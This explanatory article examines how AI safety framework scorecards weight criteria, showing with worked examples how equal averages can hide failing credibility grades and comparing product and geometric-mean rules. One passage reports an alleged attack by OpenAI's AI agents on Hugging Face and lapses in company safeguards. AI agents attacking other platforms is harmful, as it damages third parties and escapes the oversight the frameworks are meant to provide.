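# Weighting criteria in scorecards of AI safety frameworks

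## Safety frameworks and how they are graded

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will keep catastrophic risks from its most capable systems at an acceptable level. Companies usually focus on help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Outside researchers and advocacy groups have begun to grade these frameworks on several criteria, and they often publish scorecards that compare companies on the same criteria. Some also combine the grades into a single total, which requires them to decide how much each criterion should count. That decision can affect which company appears to have the best framework.

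### What a framework contains

AI safety frameworks go by different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four parts that these frameworks typically share.

In the part on risk identification, a company describes its threat models, which are the ways its systems could lead to catastrophe, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. It also sets thresholds, the points at which the risk would become unacceptable without further protection. Risk assessment covers the evaluations the company will run to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the rules for interpreting the results. Under risk mitigation, the company lists the safeguards it will use at each level of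 capability, usually with a red line at which it will stop developing or deploying the model. Risk governance covers who carries out the framework, who checks their work, and what outsiders get to see.

Together, these parts form a set of if-then commitments. METR, a research organization that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, collects examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to meet a stricter standard for security and deployment safeguards. OpenAI's policy from the same period had two levels. At the "High" level, OpenAI would not release a model until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level, it also required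 safeguards during development.

### From voluntary pledges to law

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul that May, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu AI, signed voluntary pledges. AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also pledged to manage risks effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be appropriately transparent to outsiders. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

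Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not yet published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them from February to May 2026. A grade therefore applies to one version of a framework, and a year-old scorecard may describe a version the company has since replaced.

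Legislation has made grading more consequential. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a framework. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and internal governance. If it violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

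But the statute leaves much of the substance to the company. A developer could cover all ten subjects with undemanding commitments, follow them faithfully, and satisfy the rule on compliance. Graders of effectiveness try to determine whether the framework would actually contain the risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on carrying out the law, still lists the level of detail frameworks should have among California's open design choices. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also deal with safety frameworks, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

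The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a higher standard, at least in its wording. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework for ensuring that the systemic risks from their models are acceptable, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Deciding whether a framework is state of the art requires a method for judging frameworks. Alaga and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should start building the skills to do this before the law required them.

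A poor public grade may also push companies that want to look responsible to improve their frameworks. Grades help readers too, since most lack the expertise to tell a serious framework from one that is merely reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five companies with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but found that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

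### The 2024 rubric

When Alaga and colleagues published their rubric in September 2024, only four companies had frameworks that met their definition. The rubric has seven criteria in three categories, which correspond roughly to the three outcomes of the Seoul pledge. The first category, effectiveness, is how well the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. The second, adherence, is how far the company will follow it. The third, assurance, is how far third parties can vouch for both. The seven criteria have 21 indicators between them, which are more concrete questions that help a grader reach a judgment.

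Each criterion receives a grade on a six-step scale from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grader considers how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort shown is proportionate to the stakes. An A means further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. The authors concede that the middle grades may be hard to tell apart and that different graders may score the same document differently.

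### Credibility and robustness

Credibility, one of two criteria in the effectiveness category, is the likelihood that the framework, "if adhered to", would keep risks to an acceptable level. Evaluators grade it by looking at the evidence behind a company's choice of threat models, thresholds, evaluations and safeguards.

- Causal pathways: is there a clear and logically consistent account of how the parts of the framework would lead to acceptable risk? For a biological weapons threshold, the account might run as follows. The evaluations will detect the dangerous capability in time, detection will trigger stronger safeguards, and those safeguards will stop a determined user. The conclusion fails if any one of these steps does.
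- Empirical evidence: do experiments or relevant case studies support those steps? Peer-reviewed and replicated work counts for more, although the authors accept that it will often not exist yet, and that evidence from other fields may not carry over to AI.
- Expert opinion: do people with expertise in AI safety or governance find the pathways credible? Alaga and colleagues treat this as a weaker indicator than empirical evidence, since experts can be biased and may not agree.

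Credibility does not depend on how closely a company follows industry custom, so copying an inadequate safeguard would earn no credit even if every company used it. The authors even suggest that an ideal framework might lean toward training no frontier models until someone could formally verify their safety.

The words "if adhered to" mean that a credibility grade judges how likely risks are to stay acceptable, given that the company does what it has written down. An excellent plan deserves a high grade even if the company ignores it, so a high grade does not predict that the company's systems will be safe. A low grade means that the plan is unlikely to work even if the company follows it fully.

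Robustness is the extent to which the framework allows for changes in the risks and for failures of the company's tests and safeguards. It is a criterion because many AI risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and because the methods for measuring and reducing them are new. A threat model may turn out to be wrong, or an evaluation may miss a dangerous capability. The criterion has four indicators.

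- Safety margins: does the company act earlier, or more strongly, than its best estimate of the risk would require? It might, for example, introduce safeguards before a model reaches the relevant threshold.
- Redundancies: does the company use several complementary methods, so that one can fail without disaster? Nuclear energy, aviation and cybersecurity all rely on this approach.
- Stress testing: has the company worked through worst-case scenarios, or asked independent outsiders to attack the framework's assumptions?
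- Revisions: does the company review the framework regularly and update it in light of new findings?

Alaga and colleagues ask graders to consider whether a precaution that adds robustness reduces risk enough to justify the burden it imposes. A more practical difficulty is that robustness is abstract. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study from the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues object that such a criterion identifies an important property but doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. Their more specific criteria point to a weakness in this area, as most of the twelve companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

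### Adherence and assurance

Three criteria address adherence. Feasibility concerns how difficult the commitments are to meet, given the state of the science and the company's competence and resources. Compliance concerns how likely the company is to keep its commitments, which graders judge from how it assigns responsibility and from its incentives, monitoring and oversight. Empowerment concerns how far the people who implement the framework have the resources they need and enough autonomy from, for example, the product team.

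The remaining two criteria belong to assurance. Transparency is whether the company describes its commitments clearly and completely, with reasons, so that outsiders can scrutinize them. External scrutiny is how far the company commits to periodic review by independent experts and to audits of how it implements the framework.

A recent lawsuit illustrates why the rubric separates adherence from effectiveness. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and went ahead with testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The case concerns an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the platform Hugging Face in July, and its caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The internal policies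 may not be the published framework, and no court has yet tested the allegation. But if a company did disregard its framework this way, graders would have reason to lower its grade for compliance, while its grade for credibility could stay the same.

Graders cannot learn all of this from a public document, so Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to apply the rubric. The first is a survey of independent experts, ideally more than twenty. The second is a Delphi study, in which such experts grade the framework, read one another's anonymized reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then revise their grades. The third is an audit by a third party with access to confidential information and key staff. Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for credibility and for the three adherence criteria, but also slower and dependent on the company's cooperation.

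### From grades to a total

Combining a framework's seven letter grades into a total requires converting the letters to numbers, deciding how much each criterion counts, and choosing a formula. Suppose a hypothetical framework gets a C for credibility, a B for feasibility and an A for transparency, ignoring the other four criteria. An A is worth 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 0 for an F.

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
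|---|---|---|
| Criterion | One quality on which graders judge a framework | Credibility, feasibility, transparency |
| Grade | The judgment on one criterion | C, B, A (3, 4 and 5 points) |
| Weight | The number that sets how much a criterion counts in the total | 2, 1, 1 |
| Scoring rule | The formula that turns several grades into one total | Weighted average: multiply each grade by its weight, add the results, divide by the sum of the weights |
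| Total | The single score that results | (2 × 3 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 5) ÷ 4 = 3.75 |

With equal weights, the same grades would average exactly 4. The weights also determine how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. Credibility has twice the weight of transparency here, so a gain of one point on credibility makes up for a loss of two points on transparency. Whatever the weights, the total depends on the scoring rule, and taking the lowest grade instead of an average would give a 3. Converting letters to points involves a choice too, because it treats the step from F to E as equal in value to the step from B to A.

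Alaga and colleagues proposed their grading rubric in 2024 but did not apply it to real frameworks. The groups that have published scores, including the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, use their own criteria. Alaga and colleagues recommended grading each criterion separately because a single overall score would lose important nuances. But they suspected that readers would combine the grades anyway and weight every criterion equally, so they thought an explicit formula for an overall grade might be worth having. In a footnote, they sketch one that multiplies the three categories together. The rubric assigns no weights, which they list among its limitations because the seven criteria "are unlikely to be equally important."

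## How an equally weighted average hides a failing grade

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because readers might weight every criterion equally. They write that a framework with an F on credibility and robustness but an A on all the other criteria "would not be praiseworthy". An equally weighted average can still rank such a framework above a more balanced one that is much more likely to contain the risks.

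### Two hypothetical frameworks

Suppose framework X has the grades that Alaga and colleagues describe, and framework Y has a B on both credibility and robustness and a C on the other five criteria. An A is again worth 5 points and an F is worth 0.

| Criterion | Framework X | Framework Y |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | F (0) | B (4) |
| Robustness | F (0) | B (4) |
| Feasibility | A (5) | C (3) |
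| Compliance | A (5) | C (3) |
| Empowerment | A (5) | C (3) |
| Transparency | A (5) | C (3) |
| External scrutiny | A (5) | C (3) |
| Sum | 25 | 23 |
| Average | 3.57 | 3.29 |

X ranks first, with an average closer to a B than to a C, but its F on credibility means that it is unlikely to keep risks at an acceptable level even if the company follows it fully. Its five A's mean that the company is able and likely to keep its commitments, and that outsiders can check whether it does. A reader who saw only the average might well believe that X is mostly satisfactory and has only minor areas for improvement, which is how the rubric defines a B.

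A framework that is decent on every criterion could get the same average as X. Four B's and three C's, with no failing grades, also add up to 25 points and average 3.57.

A framework can rank first and still be inadequate, because the others may be worse. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had the highest score in a ranking published in July, and that the industry as a whole was failing to combat "existential" threats.

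How much more would effectiveness have to count for Y to overtake X? Let *w* be the combined weight of credibility and robustness, which leaves 1 − *w* for the other five criteria. The totals are then:

- X: 0 × *w* + 5 × (1 − *w*) = 5 − 5*w*
- Y: 4 × *w* + 3 × (1 − *w*) = 3 + *w*

The two totals are equal when 5 − 5*w* = 3 + *w*, which gives *w* = 1/3. Both frameworks then score 3.33, and Y ranks first at any higher weight. Equal weighting gives credibility and robustness two sevenths of the total, or 28.6%, so raising their combined weight by less than five percentage points produces a tie. If effectiveness counted for half of the total, Y would lead by 3.5 to 2.5.

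### "Unweighted" is also a choice

A grader could first average the criteria within each of the rubric's three categories and then average the three category scores. This also uses equal weights, but it gives effectiveness one third of the total weight. X gets 0 for effectiveness and 5 for each of the other categories, while Y gets 4, 3 and 3. Both average 3.33, so X loses its lead even though no one decided that effectiveness matters more.

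A third option is to average the rubric's 21 indicators. Alaga and colleagues list three indicators for credibility and four for robustness, so effectiveness has seven of the 21 and again gets one third of the weight. If every indicator has the same grade as its criterion, X and Y tie once more. But the weights of individual criteria differ considerably between the three methods.

| Criterion | Equal weight per criterion | Equal weight per category | Equal weight per indicator |
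|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 14.3% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Robustness | 14.3% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Feasibility | 14.3% | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| Compliance | 14.3% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Empowerment | 14.3% | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Transparency | 14.3% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| External scrutiny | 14.3% | 16.7% | 9.5% |
| **X / Y** | **3.57 / 3.29** | **3.33 / 3.33** | **3.33 / 3.33** |

Compliance, for example, counts less than external scrutiny when the categories have equal weight, but twice as much when the indicators have equal weight. A grader could call any of these totals "unweighted".

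This problem is familiar from composite indicators such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combine several measures into one score. Most use equal weights, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which points out that "equal weighting does not mean 'no weights'". If all variables have equal weights, a category with more variables counts for more. The OECD adds that equal weighting can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the weights.

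Splitting and merging criteria can have larger effects than grouping them. Suppose a grader splits transparency into three criteria, one for each of its indicators (clarity, comprehensiveness and rationales). There are now nine criteria, and the weight of effectiveness falls to 22%. X's average rises to 3.89 and Y's falls to 3.22. If the grader instead splits credibility into its three indicators, with the same frameworks and the same judgments about them, effectiveness gets 44% of the weight and Y scores higher, by 3.44 to 2.78.

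Overlapping criteria have a similar effect, because one strength can earn credit twice. For example, a company that hires an outside team to look for weaknesses in its framework might improve its grades for both robustness and external scrutiny. Rationales might also count more than once, since graders look for them under transparency, and Alaga and colleagues note that they are particularly important for judging credibility and feasibility.

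Graders can look for such overlap by checking whether companies' scores on two criteria rise and fall together, but a strong correlation does not prove that the criteria are redundant. The OECD gives an example from an index of readiness for electronic business, in which the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Someone building the index could reasonably treat these as one measure counted twice or as two aspects of technology adoption that each deserve full weight, depending on what the index is supposed to measure.

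Equal weights may still be a sensible choice, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended them for making predictions. But someone has to decide which units to weight equally.

### Weights as rates of exchange

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains that in an average, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one variable can substitute for the other, although people often think of a weight as a criterion's importance.

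When all criteria have equal weight, a point gained on one makes up for a point lost on any other. A company can offset a drop from a B to a C on credibility by rising from a B to an A on transparency. This is how X beats Y. X is four points behind on each of the two effectiveness criteria, eight in total, but two points ahead on each of the other five, ten in total.

A grader who believes that credibility is more important than transparency must therefore also decide how many grades of transparency would make up for one grade of credibility, and may find that no number seems right. Paruolo and colleagues describe a common procedure in which experts distribute 100 tokens among the variables of an index, giving more to the more important ones. The experts think they are expressing importance, but the index's builders use their answers as exchange rates between variables.

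These rates also depend on the units. If a scorecard grades credibility from 0 to 10 and transparency from 0 to 5, equal weights make the full range of credibility worth twice the full range of transparency. "Credibility counts double" is ambiguous until the grader defines what one point represents on each scale.

An average also keeps the rate of exchange between criteria constant. Moving from F to E on credibility makes up for the same loss of transparency as moving from B to A, whatever the framework's other grades are. This is hard to reconcile with how the rubric's criteria depend on one another. Compliance is valuable because it puts the framework's safeguards into effect, so better compliance reduces the risk considerably if those safeguards would stop a determined attacker, but even perfect compliance may achieve very little if they wouldn't. X still gets the same five points for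 compliance that it would get with an A on credibility.

The same is true of transparency, to a lesser extent. A clear account of an inadequate plan has some value because outsiders can find the plan's flaws and press the company to fix them, but it doesn't make the existing plan more likely to work. A plain average lets a high grade on one criterion offset a low grade on another, however low. Multiplying the grades or setting minimum grades can limit this.

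### Stated weights and actual influence

The weights determine how far a high grade on one criterion can make up for a low grade on another. How much each criterion affects the ranking also depends on how widely its grades vary between companies. If every company gets an F on credibility, credibility cannot affect the order, even with 90% of the weight.

Paruolo and colleagues measure a variable's influence by how much the variance of the total, a standard measure of spread, would shrink on average if that variable were held fixed. They call this reduction, as a share of the total's variance, the variable's main effect. If the variable's relationship with the total is linear, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the two.

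The paper gives the example of a university dean who rates professors on publications, on teaching, and on office hours and administrative work. The dean wants the three to count equally, so each gets a weight of one third. The publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two sets of scores each have a variance of 1, and none of the three are correlated. Publications therefore account for 7/9 (78%) of the variance in the total, and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the smaller shares, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 1/9.) Despite the equal weights, the professors' ranking depends mainly on their publications.

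The dean could rescale the scores to have the same variance, but correlation can still make their influence unequal. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others. Teaching and administration reinforce each other because a professor who does well on one tends to do well on the other. Publications, which dominated before the rescaling, now have about a third of the influence of teaching.

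Paruolo and colleagues find large differences between stated weights and influence in published indices too. The Sustainable Society Index, which covered 151 countries, gave the same weight to "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World". Holding the score for resource use constant would have reduced the variance of the total by about 67%, compared with 9% for "Sustainable World". They attribute the difference to negative correlations among the index's categories.

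In the 2009 Human Development Index, by contrast, variables with unequal weights had nearly equal influence. Income per person had three times the weight of school enrollment, but their main effects were 84% and 81%. All four variables in the index were strongly correlated, so they ranked countries in much the same way, and the weights were "little more than cosmetic".

The sample grades in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* show how this could happen on a safety scorecard. Alaga and colleagues invented them for five hypothetical frameworks to demonstrate the format. Credibility grades range only from F to D, while transparency grades range from F to A. Converting the letters to points and weighting all seven criteria equally gives a squared correlation with the total of 0.97 for transparency, the highest of the seven, and 0.22 for credibility. These invented grades are not evidence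 about real companies, but published scores also differ in spread from one criterion to another.

Framework 5 has the highest average in this sample, exactly 3, or a C. It has an A on transparency and a D on credibility. The D means that the framework has major areas for improvement in whether it would work. Equal weighting does little to explain its first place, since it does at least as well as three of its four rivals on every criterion, but it does help to hide the D.

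Rescaling all criteria to the same variance is a doubtful remedy for safety grades. If every company had an E or an F on credibility, rescaling would make that one-step difference look as large as much wider differences on other criteria. Each company's score would also depend on its competitors' grades, so its total could fall because a rival improved. If the rescaling also centered scores on the average, they would no longer show that every company had done badly.

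Changing the weights does not always give each variable its declared influence. Paruolo and colleagues tried this for five indices and found positive weights that worked only for the Sustainable Society Index. In the other four, correlations in the data meant that at least one variable would have needed a negative weight, so a better score on it would lower the total. They suggest that index developers could report each variable's actual influence alongside its weight.

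Credibility is still important when all companies fail on it, even if it then has little influence on their ranking. That shared failure may be the most important result on the scorecard, but a total designed to separate companies is a poor way to report it.

### Turning letters into numbers

The averages for X and Y also depend on treating the steps between letters as equal. The rubric defines its grades in words that establish only their order. A C means a company's effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes", a D means it is not commensurate, and an F means it is far from commensurate. Alaga and colleagues do not say that the distance from D to C equals the distance from B to A.

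A grader might think a C deserves somewhat more points than equal steps give it, because a framework with a C does satisfy the core of the criterion. Suppose this grader sets a C at 3.5 points and a B at 4.25, halfway between a C and an A. An A is still worth 5 and an F 0, so X's average remains 3.57, but Y's rises to 3.71, and Y ranks first with equal weights on all seven criteria. As long as a B stays halfway between a C and an A, Y ranks first if a C is worth more than 3.33 points. A grader who thinks only excellent work deserves many points might instead set a C at 2.5 and a B at 3.75, which would lower Y's average to 2.86.

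All of these conversions are consistent with the rubric. Choosing a different one can change the ranking, just as changing the weights can, but this choice is easier to overlook because 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 looks like a neutral way to turn the letters into numbers.

Some graders choose unequal steps deliberately. Stelling and colleagues use seven levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A framework gets 10% for barely acknowledging a criterion, 25% for addressing it partially and 50% for addressing it moderately. The steps are smaller at the ends because, they argue, distinguishing complete absence from minimal presence requires more precision than distinguishing cases in the middle. This is a reason to have more levels near zero, but whether minimal presence should earn exactly 10% is a separate judgment.

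Letter grades also discard differences between frameworks with the same grade. One framework might narrowly earn a C and another narrowly miss a B, but both get 3 points. The OECD raises this objection to categorical scales in general, which exclude much of the information about how far apart the original scores were.

The assumption that grades are equally spaced can enter before anyone combines the criteria. In the survey that Alaga and colleagues propose, the organizers could report the average grade that experts gave for each criterion. If half the experts give a framework an A on credibility and half give it an F, the average is 2.5, between a D and a C, although no expert chose either grade. Reporting how many experts chose each letter would avoid converting letters to numbers and would also show the disagreement.

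### Are lopsided frameworks rare?

One could object that X is contrived. A company that writes a clear framework, gives its safety staff real authority and invites outside scrutiny would probably also gather good evidence for its safeguards. If grades usually rise and fall together, the choice of weights will seldom change the ranking, much as in the 2009 Human Development Index.

The reversal also occurs with less extreme grades. If X gets a D instead of an F on credibility and robustness, and a B instead of an A on the other five criteria, its equally weighted average is 3.43, still ahead of Y's 3.29, because a one-grade lead on five criteria more than makes up for a two-grade deficit on two. The two frameworks again tie when effectiveness has one third of the weight, because X's deficit on each effectiveness criterion is still twice its lead on each of the others.

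A framework may well also earn strong grades for transparency and procedure when its evidence is weak. The most basic reason is that transparency and procedure are easier to achieve. A company can borrow from banking or aviation to appoint a risk officer, set up a committee and describe both clearly. Showing that its safeguards would keep the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack acceptably low may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

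Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing score on every criterion. It would get 75% on risk governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting risk tolerances and justifying thresholds.

Feasibility conflicts with credibility more directly, because graders judge it by how hard the commitments are to meet. A company that promises very little can easily keep its promises, and may get good grades for both feasibility and compliance. If it instead promised not to train frontier models until someone could formally verify their safety, it would have a much stronger claim to credibility, but the necessary science may not exist, so its feasibility grade would suffer. Some of the unevenness in the grades therefore comes from the rubric itself.

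Legal penalties could strengthen this effect. A company that risks a fine for violating its own framework, as under California's SB 53, has a reason to write commitments it is certain to meet. It might make them vague, which should lower its transparency score, but it can also make undemanding commitments and state them clearly.

External reviews do not necessarily test whether a framework would work either. Anthropic's May 2025 policy provided for roughly annual third-party reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for external audit, the second-highest score among the twelve companies, while noting that such reviews would not assess how effective its controls were.

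A company can also explain itself well while reducing its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy and published extensive reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues present this as an example of how to revise a framework transparently. Whether the change made the framework less credible is a separate question. Anthropic considered the change appropriate.

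Publishing a total may encourage lopsided frameworks. If raising transparency by one grade adds as much to the score as raising credibility by one grade, a company that wants to rise in the ranking will start with whichever is easier to improve. Paruolo and colleagues mention a similar danger in higher education, where policymakers might merge universities only because a popular league table favors large ones.

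However, there are reasons to expect a company's grades to be similar across criteria. To get a top grade for transparency, a company needs to explain its choices, which is difficult if it lacks good reasons for them. Graders impressed by a well-written framework may also be generous about its evidence, which would make the grades look more uniform than they should. A company with a strong safety team will also often do better on every criterion.

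In Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve companies, risk governance has a correlation of about 0.37 with risk analysis and evaluation. Companies that do well on one tend to do somewhat better on the other, but the relationship is loose. This is only a rough test, because twelve companies are too few for a precise estimate and the two categories match the rubric's criteria only approximately.

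The gaps between criteria are wider for individual companies. Microsoft scored 90% for describing its governance structure and 75% for committing to disclose information about risks, but 7% for risk identification, tied with the lowest scores in the group. Anthropic scored 77% for the transparency of its evaluation results but 21% for risk analysis and evaluation. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate.

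None of the twelve fully resembles X, since no company scored above 50% in any of the four broad categories. Real frameworks in 2025 were mostly weak throughout, with a few strengths in procedure and disclosure. So the objection is right about the extreme case, but milder versions of the problem are plausible and partly visible in the data.

The true imbalance could also be larger than these scores suggest. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains the required commitments, and they acknowledge that they cannot judge the quality of the processes behind them with this method. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A grader assessing credibility would have to mark that framework down.

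## Scoring rules that limit how far strengths offset weaknesses

An average is compensatory, meaning a high grade on one criterion can make up for a low grade on another. X ranks above Y because its five A's outweigh its two F's. Other scoring rules limit or forbid this kind of offsetting, even when all criteria have equal weight. The table applies the main ones to X and Y, with an A worth 5 points and an F worth 0.

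| Scoring rule | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the seven grades and divide by 7 | 3.57 | 3.29 |
| Product | Multiply the seven grades | 0 | 3,888 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the seven grades and take the seventh root | 0 | 3.26 |
| Lowest grade | Take the worst of the seven grades | 0 | 3 |
| Average with a cap | Take the average, but at most 2 if credibility or robustness is below a D | 2 | 3.29 |
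| Outranking with a veto | Compare the frameworks in pairs, without a total | Does not outrank Y | Does not outrank X |

None of the alternatives puts X first, but they have costs that an average doesn't.

### Products and geometric means

Multiplying the grades gives X a total of 0 because two of its grades are 0. The geometric mean produces the same ranking as the product, but its totals are on the original grading scale.

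To weight the criteria, a grader raises each grade to the power of its weight before multiplying, with weights that add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean. The rate of exchange between two criteria then depends on the grades as well as the weights. For small changes, one point of credibility makes up for this many points of transparency:

(weight of credibility ÷ weight of transparency) × (transparency grade ÷ credibility grade)

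A weighted geometric mean is only partly compensatory, because strengths elsewhere do less to offset a low grade the closer that grade is to zero. With equal weights, if a framework has 4 points on both credibility and transparency, a small gain on one offsets an equal loss on the other. If it has 1 point on credibility and 5 on transparency, a small gain on credibility raises the overall score five times as much as the same gain on transparency.

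Under this rule, strengths can't offset a zero on any criterion, even one that a grader considers minor. X scores zero on credibility, so its total is 0 whether credibility has 50% of the weight or 1%. A framework with six A's and an F on external scrutiny gets the same total, 0, as a framework with seven F's.

### The formula in the rubric

In a footnote to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga and colleagues suggest a possible formula for an overall grade:

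(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

They had two aims, to put more weight on some things and to discourage low scores on any of them. The formula achieves only the second. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, it is the same as:

(weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3) × Effectiveness × Adherence × Assurance

The three weights combine into one constant that multiplies every framework's total, so positive weights cannot change any ranking.

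Suppose framework Z has a D on credibility and robustness and an A on the other five criteria. If a category's score is the average of its criteria, Z gets 2 for effectiveness, 5 for adherence and 5 for assurance, for a product of 50. Y gets 4, 3 and 3, for a product of 36. A grader who cares mainly about effectiveness might give it a weight of 10 and the other categories a weight of 1. Z then leads by 500 to 360, which is the same ratio as before.

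When category scores are multiplied, weights affect the ranking only if they are exponents. If the grader squares effectiveness, Z gets 2² × 5 × 5 = 100 and Y gets 4² × 3 × 3 = 144, so Y ranks higher. In a weighted geometric mean of the three categories, Y overtakes Z once effectiveness has more than about 42% of the weight. In a weighted average of the same scores, effectiveness would need more than 50%.

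The footnote also doesn't specify how to combine the grades of a category's criteria into a category score, and averaging them can again hide a failing grade. For example, a framework with an F on credibility and an A on everything else, including robustness, would average 2.5 for effectiveness, so its product would be 2.5 × 5 × 5 = 62.5. That is well above Y's 36 and just below the 64 that a framework with straight B's would get. If the grader used the lower of the two effectiveness grades, or their geometric mean, the product would be 0.

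### Why multiplying makes sense

The best argument for multiplying scores comes from probability. A framework keeps risk acceptable only if the company follows it and it works when followed. The chance of both is the chance that the company follows the framework times the chance that it works if followed.

Suppose a framework has a 10% chance of working if followed, and the company is 95% likely to follow it. The chance that the framework keeps risk acceptable is 10% × 95% = 9.5%. The average, 52.5%, isn't the probability of any relevant outcome, although it looks like slightly better than even odds.

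An average can also rank frameworks in the wrong order. One framework might have a 30% chance of working and a 95% chance of being followed by the company, while another has 60% for both. The first has the higher average (62.5% against 60%), but multiplying the two chances shows that the second is more likely to keep risk acceptable (36% against 28.5%).

The argument fits the rubric unusually well because a grade for effectiveness already assumes that the company follows the framework. Effectiveness and adherence also don't need to be independent. Stricter commitments may be both more effective and harder to keep, but multiplying the two probabilities is still correct if both describe the same framework.

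It does simplify, though. Adherence can be partial, since a company may follow the easy parts of its framework and skip the rest. Risks might also stay acceptable even if the company ignores its framework, for example because a model turns out to lack the dangerous capability. And letter grades are not probabilities, so the rubric's definition of a C doesn't support converting it to a probability of 0.6.

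The argument also doesn't justify multiplying all seven criteria, because some of them overlap. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment all bear on whether the company will follow the framework, and the rubric covers resources under both feasibility and empowerment. If a shortage of staff leaves a company with a 70% chance of keeping its commitments, and a grader therefore gives it 0.7 on all three criteria, their product is 0.34 because the same obstacle is counted three times. Multiplying just two judgments, one about effectiveness and one about adherence, is more defensible.

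### Does assurance belong in the product?

The formula in the footnote also multiplies by assurance, which is harder to justify. Assurance is mostly evidence about the other two categories, and a framework can work even if outsiders can't see it.

If a framework has a 90% chance of working and the company has a 90% chance of following it, the chance of keeping risk acceptable is 81%. Multiplying by a score of 0.2 for assurance would reduce this to 16%. The result would mix how safe the framework is with how much outsiders know about it, so it would no longer estimate the risk.

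There are still reasons to penalize secrecy. Outside reviewers find blind spots that a company can then fix, and a company that expects an audit is more likely to keep its promises. But a grader can count both effects by raising the estimates for effectiveness and adherence. Alaga and colleagues also want companies to be "penalized for being insufficiently transparent" because vague commitments are hard to assess. Such a penalty gives companies an incentive to be more transparent, which is a good reason to include it in a public scorecard.

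A grader could instead use assurance to decide how far to trust the other grades. When assurance is low, the estimate would move toward the typical figure for frameworks that outsiders know nothing about. If that figure is 30% and the grader gives the evidence about a particular framework a weight of 0.2, the estimate of 81% becomes 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40. This is closer to how evidence should be weighed, but it would also raise an estimate of 9.5% to 26%, so a company with a bad plan would gain by hiding it. A scorecard could avoid this by assuming the worst about whatever a company doesn't disclose, or by publishing assurance next to the product as a measure of confidence. The second option is simpler and keeps the meaning of the product clear.

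### Where zero lies

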